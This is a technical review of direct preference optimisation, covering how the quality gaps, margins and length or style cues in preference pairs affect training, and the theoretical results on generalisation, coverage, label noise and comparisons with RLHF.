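The main experiment tested general ability, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which averaged 57.5, and the rejected answers came from one with 1.5 billion, which averaged 45.8. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. Tülu 3's original preference data, with answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

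Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but once those answers matched the trained model's quality, improving them further made little difference.

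However, training Tülu on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made it worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are much better than anything the model writes, lowering the probability of the rejected one discourages good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that pairs from two search models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered a stronger model's score on one question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points, despite the gap between those two models.

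Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a vector of weights. They use a simplified preference loss that moves the student's weights towards those of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. The difference between the teachers' weights points partly towards the correct weights, even if both teachers are poor. It also includes the teachers' errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are almost always nearly unrelated to the student's errors, so they rarely reinforce them. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof only makes the hypothesis plausible for them.

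### Can both be right?

The teams' different tests explain some of the disagreement. Both trained the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen answers raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 7.1 to 8.7 points, but raised scores for knowledge, instruction-following and maths by only 0.7 to 3.1 points. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, most of which test abilities like these. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 15.8 with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 36.1 with answers from the 3-billion-parameter one, while scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU rose only from 67.4 to 69.4.

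The two teams may also have studied different ranges of quality gaps. If gains level off beyond a moderate gap, and all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were past that point, widening them further would have done little. This is hard to check because the teams measured quality on different scales.

Preference datasets also differ in whether the chosen answers are worth imitating. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers alone raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, almost as much as DPO did. Geng and colleagues used chosen answers from weaker models, and SFT on those made their models worse, so any gain from preference training had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

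A formula that Pan and colleagues derive accommodates both results. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_c and π_r, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x))^(1/β)

An answer becomes more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, the reference model writes good ones 60% of the time, and 50% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones are good. SFT on the chosen answers would pull the model down towards 50%. With β = 1, the formula gives good answers a weight of 0.6 × 0.5/0.3 = 1 and bad answers a weight of 0.4 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.29, so the DPO model would write good answers 78% of the time, a higher rate than in either the chosen or the rejected answers. This effect is called delta learning.

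If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β is still 1, π_r cancels π_ref and the optimal policy is π_c, so its answers are on average no better than the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues emphasise this case and say it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than the chosen ones. Their formula doesn't imply that in general, and Geng and colleagues' results contradict it.

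In a preference dataset, the chosen answers should probably be at least about as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones. Improving the chosen answers further seems to help mainly with judged chat quality.

### Pairs of reasoning traces

Lee and colleagues tested how much the correctness of the final answer matters in maths. They sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from one model and trained another 8-billion-parameter model on each combination of correct and incorrect solutions. The trained model scored about 71.1% on maths before DPO. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs in which both solutions were wrong gave the worst, 71.9%. Even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones raised the score slightly.

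Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. However, the reversed pairs do not clearly support this. Unless the incorrect solutions were better reasoned, a gain that remains after the labels are reversed may come from something other than the preference, such as exposure to more mathematical text.

In another experiment, they took all the rejected solutions from the same 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from progressively stronger models. Scores on maths, the training domain, changed little, but scores on science questions and programming rose steadily. Preference pairs that seem equally useful in the training domain can therefore differ in their effect outside it. The experiment compared only DPO datasets, so it doesn't show whether DPO generalises better than other methods. A stronger source also improves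 the chosen solutions as well as widening the gap between chosen and rejected, so either or both could explain the gains.

### Pairs with a small margin

The two answers in a preference pair often have similar scores. In the version of UltraFeedback that Pang and colleagues used, with about 61,000 pairs, the scores differed by less than 1.5 points in about half of the pairs. They divided the dataset into three groups by this margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the margin narrowed. Training on pairs with close scores was also slower, with a higher loss and a smaller gap between the implicit rewards.

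They also trained on 2,000 pairs with tied scores, to test whether answer quality matters when both answers in a pair are equally good. With Llama, pairs of good answers led to a length-controlled win rate of 2.68% and pairs of bad answers to 2.88%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 4.20% and 3.27%. All four are poor, and which kind of pair is better depends on the model. High-quality answers evidently do little for DPO if the chosen answer is no better than the rejected one, which also follows from the formula when π_c equals π_r.

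Researchers usually discard pairs whose two answers have similar scores, but Pang and colleagues argue that the chosen answers in these pairs are still useful for SFT. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with the widest score gaps first and moves towards narrower ones, then switches to SFT for the last 7,387 pairs, whose scores differ by less than half a point. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 14.42%, against 9.37% for ordinary DPO.

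This result is fragile. Extending SFT to all pairs less than one point apart reduced the win rate to 6.48%, below that of ordinary DPO. Using the closest tenth of the pairs for DPO and the next closest tenth for SFT gave a win rate of 8.72%. That fits the claim that the closest pairs harm DPO, but it also means the method needs accurate scores, and scores are least reliable for close pairs.

### Length as a misleading cue

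If chosen answers are usually longer, a model can reduce the DPO loss by favouring length. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how often this happens when a larger model writes all the chosen answers and a smaller one all the rejected answers:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference (characters) |
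| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4B and 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| Many models, with an AI judge | 55.3% | 64 |

Always choosing the longer answer, regardless of content, would match the label in 87% of the Gemma pairs, which is more often than Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another.

A model that learns to prefer length can then appear to have improved, because judges also tend to favour long answers. Pang and colleagues report results for SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. With Llama-3-8B, it had a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.43%, against 16.77% for ordinary DPO. After adjustment for length, SelectiveDPO no longer had an advantage, scoring 8.85% against 9.37% for ordinary DPO.

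The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

loss = −log σ( (β / |y_c|) log (π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − (β / |y_r|) log (π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

Here |y_c| and |y_r| are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The ordinary log-ratios are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2β only because the chosen answer is longer. After normalisation both log-ratios are 0.01 and the margin is zero. Normalised log-ratios are much smaller, so this version needs a much larger β.

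Length normalisation removes the arithmetical advantage of long answers, but not the correlation between an answer's length and whether it was chosen. If the chosen answers are nearly always longer, the model can still lower the loss by favouring tokens typical of long answers.

There is little direct evidence that the remedy works. Curci and colleagues cite the Tülu 3 developers' finding that the normalised loss performs better than the original and reduces length bias. Their own experiments can't test this, because they used the normalised loss throughout.

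### Other cues that accompany the label

Length is only the easiest such cue to measure. Curci and colleagues show that if a fraction p_c of the chosen answers and a fraction p_r of the rejected answers have some feature, the feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If 90% of one model's answers contain bold text and 30% of the other's do, a classifier that looks only for bold text will be right 80% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure, which assumes that the models write their answers independently.

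A simple classifier could often tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only formatting features such as bold text and hash signs, without length. On answers to school maths problems from one pair of OLMo models, it scored a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so 100% of the time.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an existing dataset but replaced its answers with answers from a single pair of models. The original answers came from many models and had labels from an AI judge. For the small model OLMo2-1B-SFT, DPO on the original dataset raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while DPO on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Across their experiments, training accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs, so the models got better at predicting the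 labels but not at the tasks. This is consistent with the models learning style, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences to see whether performance recovered.

The finding conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success with single pairs. In one of their tests, on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, answers from two Qwen models gave an average of 55.0, against 54.8 for OLMo's original preference data. The two teams used different generators and mostly different students, and neither set of experiments shows which difference matters.

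Drawing answers from more models should weaken the link between style and label, because no one model is then always on the chosen side. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same series in UltraFeedback's pool for this reason. Curci and colleagues tested the idea with nine models, using benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which model's answer to prefer. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B. A third model improved slightly and a fourth did not, and all four stayed well below the results from the judged dataset.

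## Theory: what can be guaranteed beyond the training pairs

A preference dataset contains a tiny sample of the prompts and answers that a model will handle in use. Theorists have proved, under strong assumptions, that a DPO model will rank new pairs correctly. They have also studied what DPO does with answers that appear in no training pair, and most of those results identify risks.

### Ranking new pairs

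*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) defines the generalisation error as the share of new pairs, drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, on which the margin is zero or negative. Its running example is a set of statements that Anthropic compiled to test for personality traits. Each prompt asks whether the model would say one of these statements, and the answer is "Yes" or "No". A model trained to be risk-averse should answer "Yes" to a statement about playing it safe.

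Before choosing a token, a language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer turns the embedding into token probabilities. Im and Li assume that the embeddings form two clusters for each trait, one for statements that express the trait and one for statements that express its opposite. The two clusters lie on opposite sides of a centre shared by all traits, and the line joining one trait's clusters is at right angles to the line for any other trait. Within each cluster, the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and all examples have the same chosen and rejected answers, each a single token.

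Under these assumptions, the margin on any pair, including a new one, grows at a rate proportional to

average over training pairs of [ β² × gradient weight × answer overlap × embedding similarity ]

The gradient weight is the σ term from the DPO gradient. The answer overlap is 2 if the training pair has the same chosen and rejected tokens as the new pair, −2 if they are reversed, and 0 if the pairs have no tokens in common. The embedding similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings, which is positive when they point in similar directions. Training on one risk-averse statement therefore raises the margin on another. Training on a risk-seeking statement also raises it, because the labels are reversed and the embedding points the other way, so the overlap and the similarity are both negative and their product is positive. A component shared by all the embeddings weakens this second effect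 because it makes the embeddings of opposite statements more similar.

Most generalisation theory concerns models trained until the loss is almost as low as possible, whereas developers usually stop DPO much earlier. Im and Li follow the margins for a limited time, after which every training margin lies between 0.03 and 1.1. At that point, with high probability, the generalisation error is at most

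2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

where K is the number of traits and Q is the number of training examples in each cluster. More examples eventually reduce the bound, and more traits increase it.

The formula is useful mainly for these trends, because even with a single trait, its upper limit on the error rate does not fall below 1 until each cluster has more than five billion examples. Im and Li also derive a tighter version, but its assumptions are just as demanding. The shared component can be at most half as long as the component that identifies a trait, which would limit the cosine similarity between the centres of different traits' clusters to 0.2. In Llama-2-7B, however, Im and Li found that the similarity between traits was high, although the traits were nearly at right angles after the shared component was subtracted. When they trained all of Llama 2's weights on between one and 16 traits,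 margins on both training and test statements grew more slowly with more traits, as the theory predicts.

Longer answers are harder to analyse. Each token has its own embedding, which depends on all the tokens before it, so a change that helps at one position can hurt at another. Im and Li write out the resulting equation, which has extra terms for these interactions, but do not derive a guarantee from it, so the theorem for answers like "Yes" and "No" does not cover essays or computer programs.

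### Wrong labels

Im and Li's guarantee assumes that every label is correct. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) relaxes this assumption by reversing each label with probability ε. At the start of training every pair has the same gradient weight, so reversed labels cancel correct ones and leave a fraction 1 − 2ε of the original signal. If 30% of the labels are wrong, 40% of the signal remains, and on average it still points in the right direction.

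The theorem makes this precise for a single pair of clusters, again with one-token answers. It places the embeddings on a sphere, which is realistic in one respect: in Llama-3.1-8B, their lengths varied by less than 1%. With N training examples, the bound on the error holds as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N)

Here γ measures how tightly the embeddings cluster, and C is a constant. Below this threshold, the bound does not depend on ε and shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. At ε = ½ the labels are random and the expected error is 50%.

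Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 reduces √(log N / N) from 0.21 to 0.03, so a larger dataset tolerates noise closer to 50%. Looser clusters lower this tolerance because the factor (2 + γ)/γ grows as γ shrinks, from 2 at γ = 2 to 21 at γ = 0.1. Offsetting a tenfold increase in this factor takes more than a hundred times as much data. The result also applies to other losses that depend on the margin, including that of SLiC-HF.

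Im and Li also analyse the case where labellers make more mistakes on close pairs, which is probably more realistic than uniform noise. Neither noise model covers errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones, and collecting more labels does not cancel these errors.

### From a low loss to accurate ranking

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, do not assume clusters or one-token answers. They study contextual preference accuracy, which is the probability that, on a new pair, the policy makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other than the reference model does. A tie counts as half. DPO software records the same accuracy during training, but on a sample of pairs instead of the whole distribution.

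People disagree, so even a perfect model can't reach 100%. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 73%. The loss has a floor for the same reason. With 73% agreement on every pair, no predictor can have an average loss below 0.582. Wills and colleagues call the distance above the floor the excess risk, and relate it to accuracy by

best possible accuracy − policy's accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess risk)

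A policy with an average loss of 0.587 has an excess risk of 0.005, so its accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing accuracy within one point of the best would require an excess risk of 0.00005.

The proof starts from the fact that the excess risk on a pair is the KL divergence between people's preference probabilities and the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, if this divergence is small, the probabilities are close. The model can rank a pair wrongly only if its probability and people's lie on opposite sides of 50%. If the two are also close, both must be near 50%, where a wrong ranking lowers accuracy only slightly.

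This is a standard property of the logistic loss, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge, and their contribution is to apply it to DPO. The excess risk in the inequality also concerns new pairs, whereas training lowers the loss on the training pairs. A further theorem addresses this difference for one family of neural networks with bounded scores. It adds one term for the network's flexibility and another that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training pairs.

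### Preferences that no scores can fit

Their main result concerns an error that neither more data nor a larger model can remove. Suppose that the labels come from three equally large groups of people:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of all people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To predict these majorities, A's score would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, which is impossible. The three differences always sum to zero:

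(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

DPO's implicit rewards are scores, so they obey this equation however many parameters the model has.

A two-to-one majority has log-odds of log 2, or 0.69, so the three log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over randomly drawn sets of three answers, and it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

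If the three comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.693 and an accuracy of 50%. A predictor free to treat each pair separately would reach a loss of 0.637 and an accuracy of 67%. Ranking the answers A, B, C would match the majority on two pairs but not the third, for an accuracy of 56%.

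Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest excess risk attainable with scores is at most triangle-curl divided by 24, plus a term for the network's limits. In this example, drawing answers at random with replacement gives a bound of 0.040, and the true value is 0.038. For one family of networks, they show that enlarging the network can make its term as small as desired but doesn't change the curl term. If the preference probabilities and the scores are suitably bounded, triangle-curl also gives a lower limit on the excess risk, so the error is unavoidable.

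The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they are not cyclic. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model implies that 88% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 73%, the model's scores can rank the three answers correctly but cannot match all three percentages.

An explicit reward model also assigns one score to each answer, so standard RLHF has the same limitation. Triangle-curl is a reason to doubt that any score-based method can represent a divided population, but it is not a reason to prefer either DPO or its rivals.

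High contextual preference accuracy does not show that the model writes better answers, as Wills and colleagues emphasise. If the rejected answer was 100 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model and is 50 times as likely under the policy, the pair counts as correct, even though the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected answer. Both answers may also have lost probability to a third answer.

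### A perfect loss and an unjudged answer

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give a small example of that last possibility. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one pair, in which A is chosen and B rejected. Nobody has judged C. The table adds one more policy to theirs:

| Policy | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unjudged) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
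| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| DPO with zero loss | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| DPO with zero loss | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| SFT with zero loss | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the probability of A has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, so its implicit reward is negative. But the probability of B has fallen to zero, so its implicit reward is minus infinity, the margin is infinite and the loss is zero. Any other policy that gives A some probability and B none also has zero loss, however much it gives C, because the loss contains no term for C. SFT on the chosen answer, by contrast, is minimised only by a policy that always writes A.

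Real training never reaches zero loss. With β at 0.1 and A's probability at 0.2, reducing the loss even to 0.049 would require B's probability to fall to about 10⁻¹⁴. But no value of the loss determines C's probability, so the ambiguity is there even when the loss is above zero.

Yin and colleagues think this could be beneficial. If A is a correct program and C is a faster one that no programmer thought of, moving probability to C improves the model beyond its data. But if C is a broken program, the same shift makes the model worse. The training pair is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises from A and B to C.

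RLHF also has to guess about C, but the guess is explicit in the reward model's score. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C at 1, −1 and 0, and β is 1. There is then a unique optimal policy, which gives them probabilities of 0.59, 0.05 and 0.36. If the reward model wrongly scored C at 3, C's probability would rise to 0.92. Reinforcement learning avoids the ambiguity in DPO's objective but cannot correct a bad reward model.

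### Coverage

The general name for this problem is coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the distribution that supplied the data, which they take to be the reference model:

largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

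Global coverage requires one finite C that works for every policy, while local coverage requires C to work only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is far harder to satisfy because the possible policies include one that always writes the same long answer. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, C must be at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

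Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for a performance guarantee. For example, there might be three possible answers, A, B and C, where both the reference model and the best policy write only A and B, so C never appears in the data. A DPO policy could learn implicit rewards that are almost right for A and B, with both log-ratios too low by 0.05. It would then give A and B about 95% of the probability they should have, and the other 5% would go to C. Because the reference model never writes C, the policy's KL divergence from it would be infinite, and its score on the RLHF objective would be minus infinity.

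A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite. The guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for DPO under global coverage reflects this, because the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

C × √(average squared error of the implicit reward)

With C at 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the bound would be useless for any realistic error.

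RLHF needs only local coverage because it measures the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts to produce C, C appears among the samples, and the penalty rises because C is much more probable under the policy than under the reference model. DPO has no such check because it measures log-ratios only on the answers in its dataset.

The KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, and the optimal policy must do at least as well on the RLHF objective, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form as DPO's, but with C taken only over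 policies within this limit.

The comparison favours RLHF, but it assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise the scores. The local version of C can also grow exponentially with the KL limit, so RLHF's guarantee may be weak even though it is never worse than DPO's.

Song and colleagues tested the explanation with HyPO, a method that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss but needs no reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The lack of this penalty therefore seems to explain part of DPO's disadvantage. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may also generalise better.

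### How a model can extrapolate correctly

Coverage looks hopeless if every answer is a separate case, but a network represents answers by shared features, so learning about some of them changes its estimates for others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by two features:

| Answer | Features | True reward | Starting probability | Probability after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
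| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| B | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| C | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

(The table swaps the published example's reward weights to fit the argument, because the original weights would make C the worst answer.) The data compare only A and B. If scores are linear in the features, learning that B scores 4.5 higher than A implies that C scores 4.5 higher than B. The last column shows the optimal policy with β at 4.5. B, the chosen answer in most pairs, has become less likely, and so has A, because probability has moved to C, a better answer that is not in the data. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore not always a sign of failure.

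The same training would have raised C's probability even if C were terrible for a reason the two features don't capture. Song and colleagues simulated both situations. With 100 answers described by 16 features and comparisons among only 50 of them, DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among the 50. With 500 unrelated answers and comparisons among half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though nothing in the data indicated whether those answers were good.

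Whether DPO generalises to unseen answers therefore depends on whether the network's features correspond to what people value. Researchers can assume this in a proof, but they need experiments to check it.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study DPO when the policy is not expressive enough to represent the true reward. DPO then learns the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to people's, with each comparison weighted by how often it appears in the data.

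This weighting can lead to a bad policy even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. Suppose that A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and that the policy has a single adjustable number θ. It gives the three answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. With β at 1, the results are as follows:

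| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (θ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO raises θ to 1 because that value correctly predicts how often people prefer A to C. This almost eliminates B, the best answer, and lowers the average reward below its starting value. If the three comparisons were equally common, θ would fall to about −0.43 and B would become more likely. The outcome depends on which answers the developers compared, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

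RLHF with the same one-parameter policy does better because it learns the rewards separately from the policy. The reward model can learn that B is best even though the policy can't represent all three rewards, and the policy is then optimised for the best trade-off it can represent. If the reward model is accurate, the policy's average reward can't fall below the reference model's, since keeping the reference model is always an option. Here too the advantage disappears if the reward model is wrong.

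This error is separate from triangle-curl. Gopalan and colleagues assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and attribute the error to the policy's limits, while Wills and colleagues show what goes wrong when preferences don't follow that model. A real model is much more flexible than a policy with one parameter, and nobody has established how often such reversals occur in practice. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the implicit rewards are less restricted. In their experiments, AuxDPO predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

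### Near-certain preferences

Beta is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model, but its effect weakens as people's preferences approach unanimity. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the DPO loss on that comparison is lowest when the log-odds of A against B have risen by log(p / (1 − p)) / β. With β at 0.1:

| Share preferring A | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| 73% | 10 |
| 99% | 46 |
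| 99.99% | 92 |
| 100% | No limit |

Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that DPO overfits deterministic or nearly deterministic preferences and ignores the KL regularisation, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023). Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preference in them looks deterministic, even if a second labeller would have disagreed. In practice, early stopping limits how far the policy moves, as does the fact that a change made for one pair affects many others.

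Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss for a pair as

(β × log-ratio of chosen answer − β × log-ratio of rejected answer − ½)²

This loss is zero when the log-odds have risen by 1/(2β), and it increases again if they rise further. When β is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 5, so the odds of the chosen answer grow by a factor of about 150 and then stop growing. The survey also reports a small simulated experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

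IPO solves only part of the problem. *Preference as Reward* points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves from its starting point. In Yin and colleagues' example, a policy could meet IPO's target exactly and still give C a probability of 0.8. Song and colleagues prove that neither IPO nor DPO has a performance guarantee without global coverage.

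### Why reinforcement learning might help even when the optima coincide

Limited coverage and limited policies can each lead DPO and RLHF to different solutions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same optima, for any amount of data and any coverage, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, that set includes the best solution, and both methods optimise perfectly. Reinforcement learning also adds no information about what people want, because RLHF's reward model is trained on the same pairs that DPO uses.

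The difference nevertheless persisted in experiments designed to remove it. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions so that the optimiser could not explain the result. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference hardly changed with dataset size.

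Several explanations for the advantage of online training did not fit well. Regularisation was an unlikely cause because the online and offline versions used the same form. If extra samples simply made optimisation easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training should have helped, but it made almost no difference. Online training also improved a DPO model when all the original data came from a single SFT model, which counts against the idea that reward models benefit only from more varied data. Better generalisation by the reward model was a more promising explanation, since explicit reward models were better than DPO models at picking good summaries from new samples. They were also better on held-out pairs similar to the training pairs, so the explanation has to cover more than unfamiliar data.

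Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model scores a finished answer, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum of terms for individual tokens, so each term has to reflect the value of everything that might follow.

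If networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, a limited number of preference pairs will be enough to train a simple reward model that judges responses well. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well but are not optimal for any simple reward model. With unlimited data, reinforcement learning should lose this advantage, because the pairs would be enough to determine the best policy directly.

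The hypothesis predicts that online training won't help when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, which need very little planning, online training improved the DPO model's win rate by only about one point. It also did not help when the score was word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. In ordinary summarisation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is simpler than writing them.

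These tests support the hypothesis but don't isolate it, because shortening the summaries or changing the score alters more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found the least evidence against it. If the hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning should have a larger advantage on tasks that require long plans and a smaller one where writing an answer is little harder than checking it.

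### A guarantee against over-optimisation

Some variants of DPO have guarantees that hold even when coverage is incomplete. They rely on pessimism, treating an answer as worse when the data provide little evidence about it. Earlier versions required either knowledge of the distribution that produced the answers or a base policy suitably related to it. Developers often have neither. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback came from many models, some of them proprietary.

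*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, a method that avoids this requirement. PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each, using a version of the DPO loss that targets slightly smaller margins. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns it, apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

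Suppose that two policies trained on different subsets give these probabilities, and ignore the correction:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lowest | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| B (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C (unjudged) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Simple averaging would give C a probability of 0.28. PEPO gives it 0.15, because the policies disagree about it. Nobody can compute the rescaled probabilities directly for a language model, for the same reason nobody can compute Z(x). PEPO draws an answer from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. In this example it would accept 65% of the answers it draws. It needs more attempts when the policies disagree more.

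PEPO is guaranteed, given enough training pairs, to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Standard DPO has no such guarantee and can do worse than a well-covered policy because of errors on answers that the data barely cover. PEPO also outperformed DPO in experiments on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

However, the proof treats every combination of prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table, so learning about one gives no information about another. It shows that PEPO avoids a particular kind of failure, but doesn't address whether a network extends its preferences correctly to new material. Disagreement between the policies is also an imperfect warning. If they all make the same mistake about C, perhaps because they started from the same model, taking the lowest probability won't remove it.

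### What theory can settle

No theorem establishes that DPO generalises better than SFT or reinforcement learning. The ranking guarantees apply to new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, so they don't cover a change of domain or language. They also concern choosing between two given answers, which SFT isn't designed to do, and they don't compare DPO with SFT.

The coverage results favour RLHF over DPO, but they compare guarantees, which describe the worst policy consistent with the assumptions. A real training run may find a much better policy, and a method with a weaker guarantee may still perform better on a given task.

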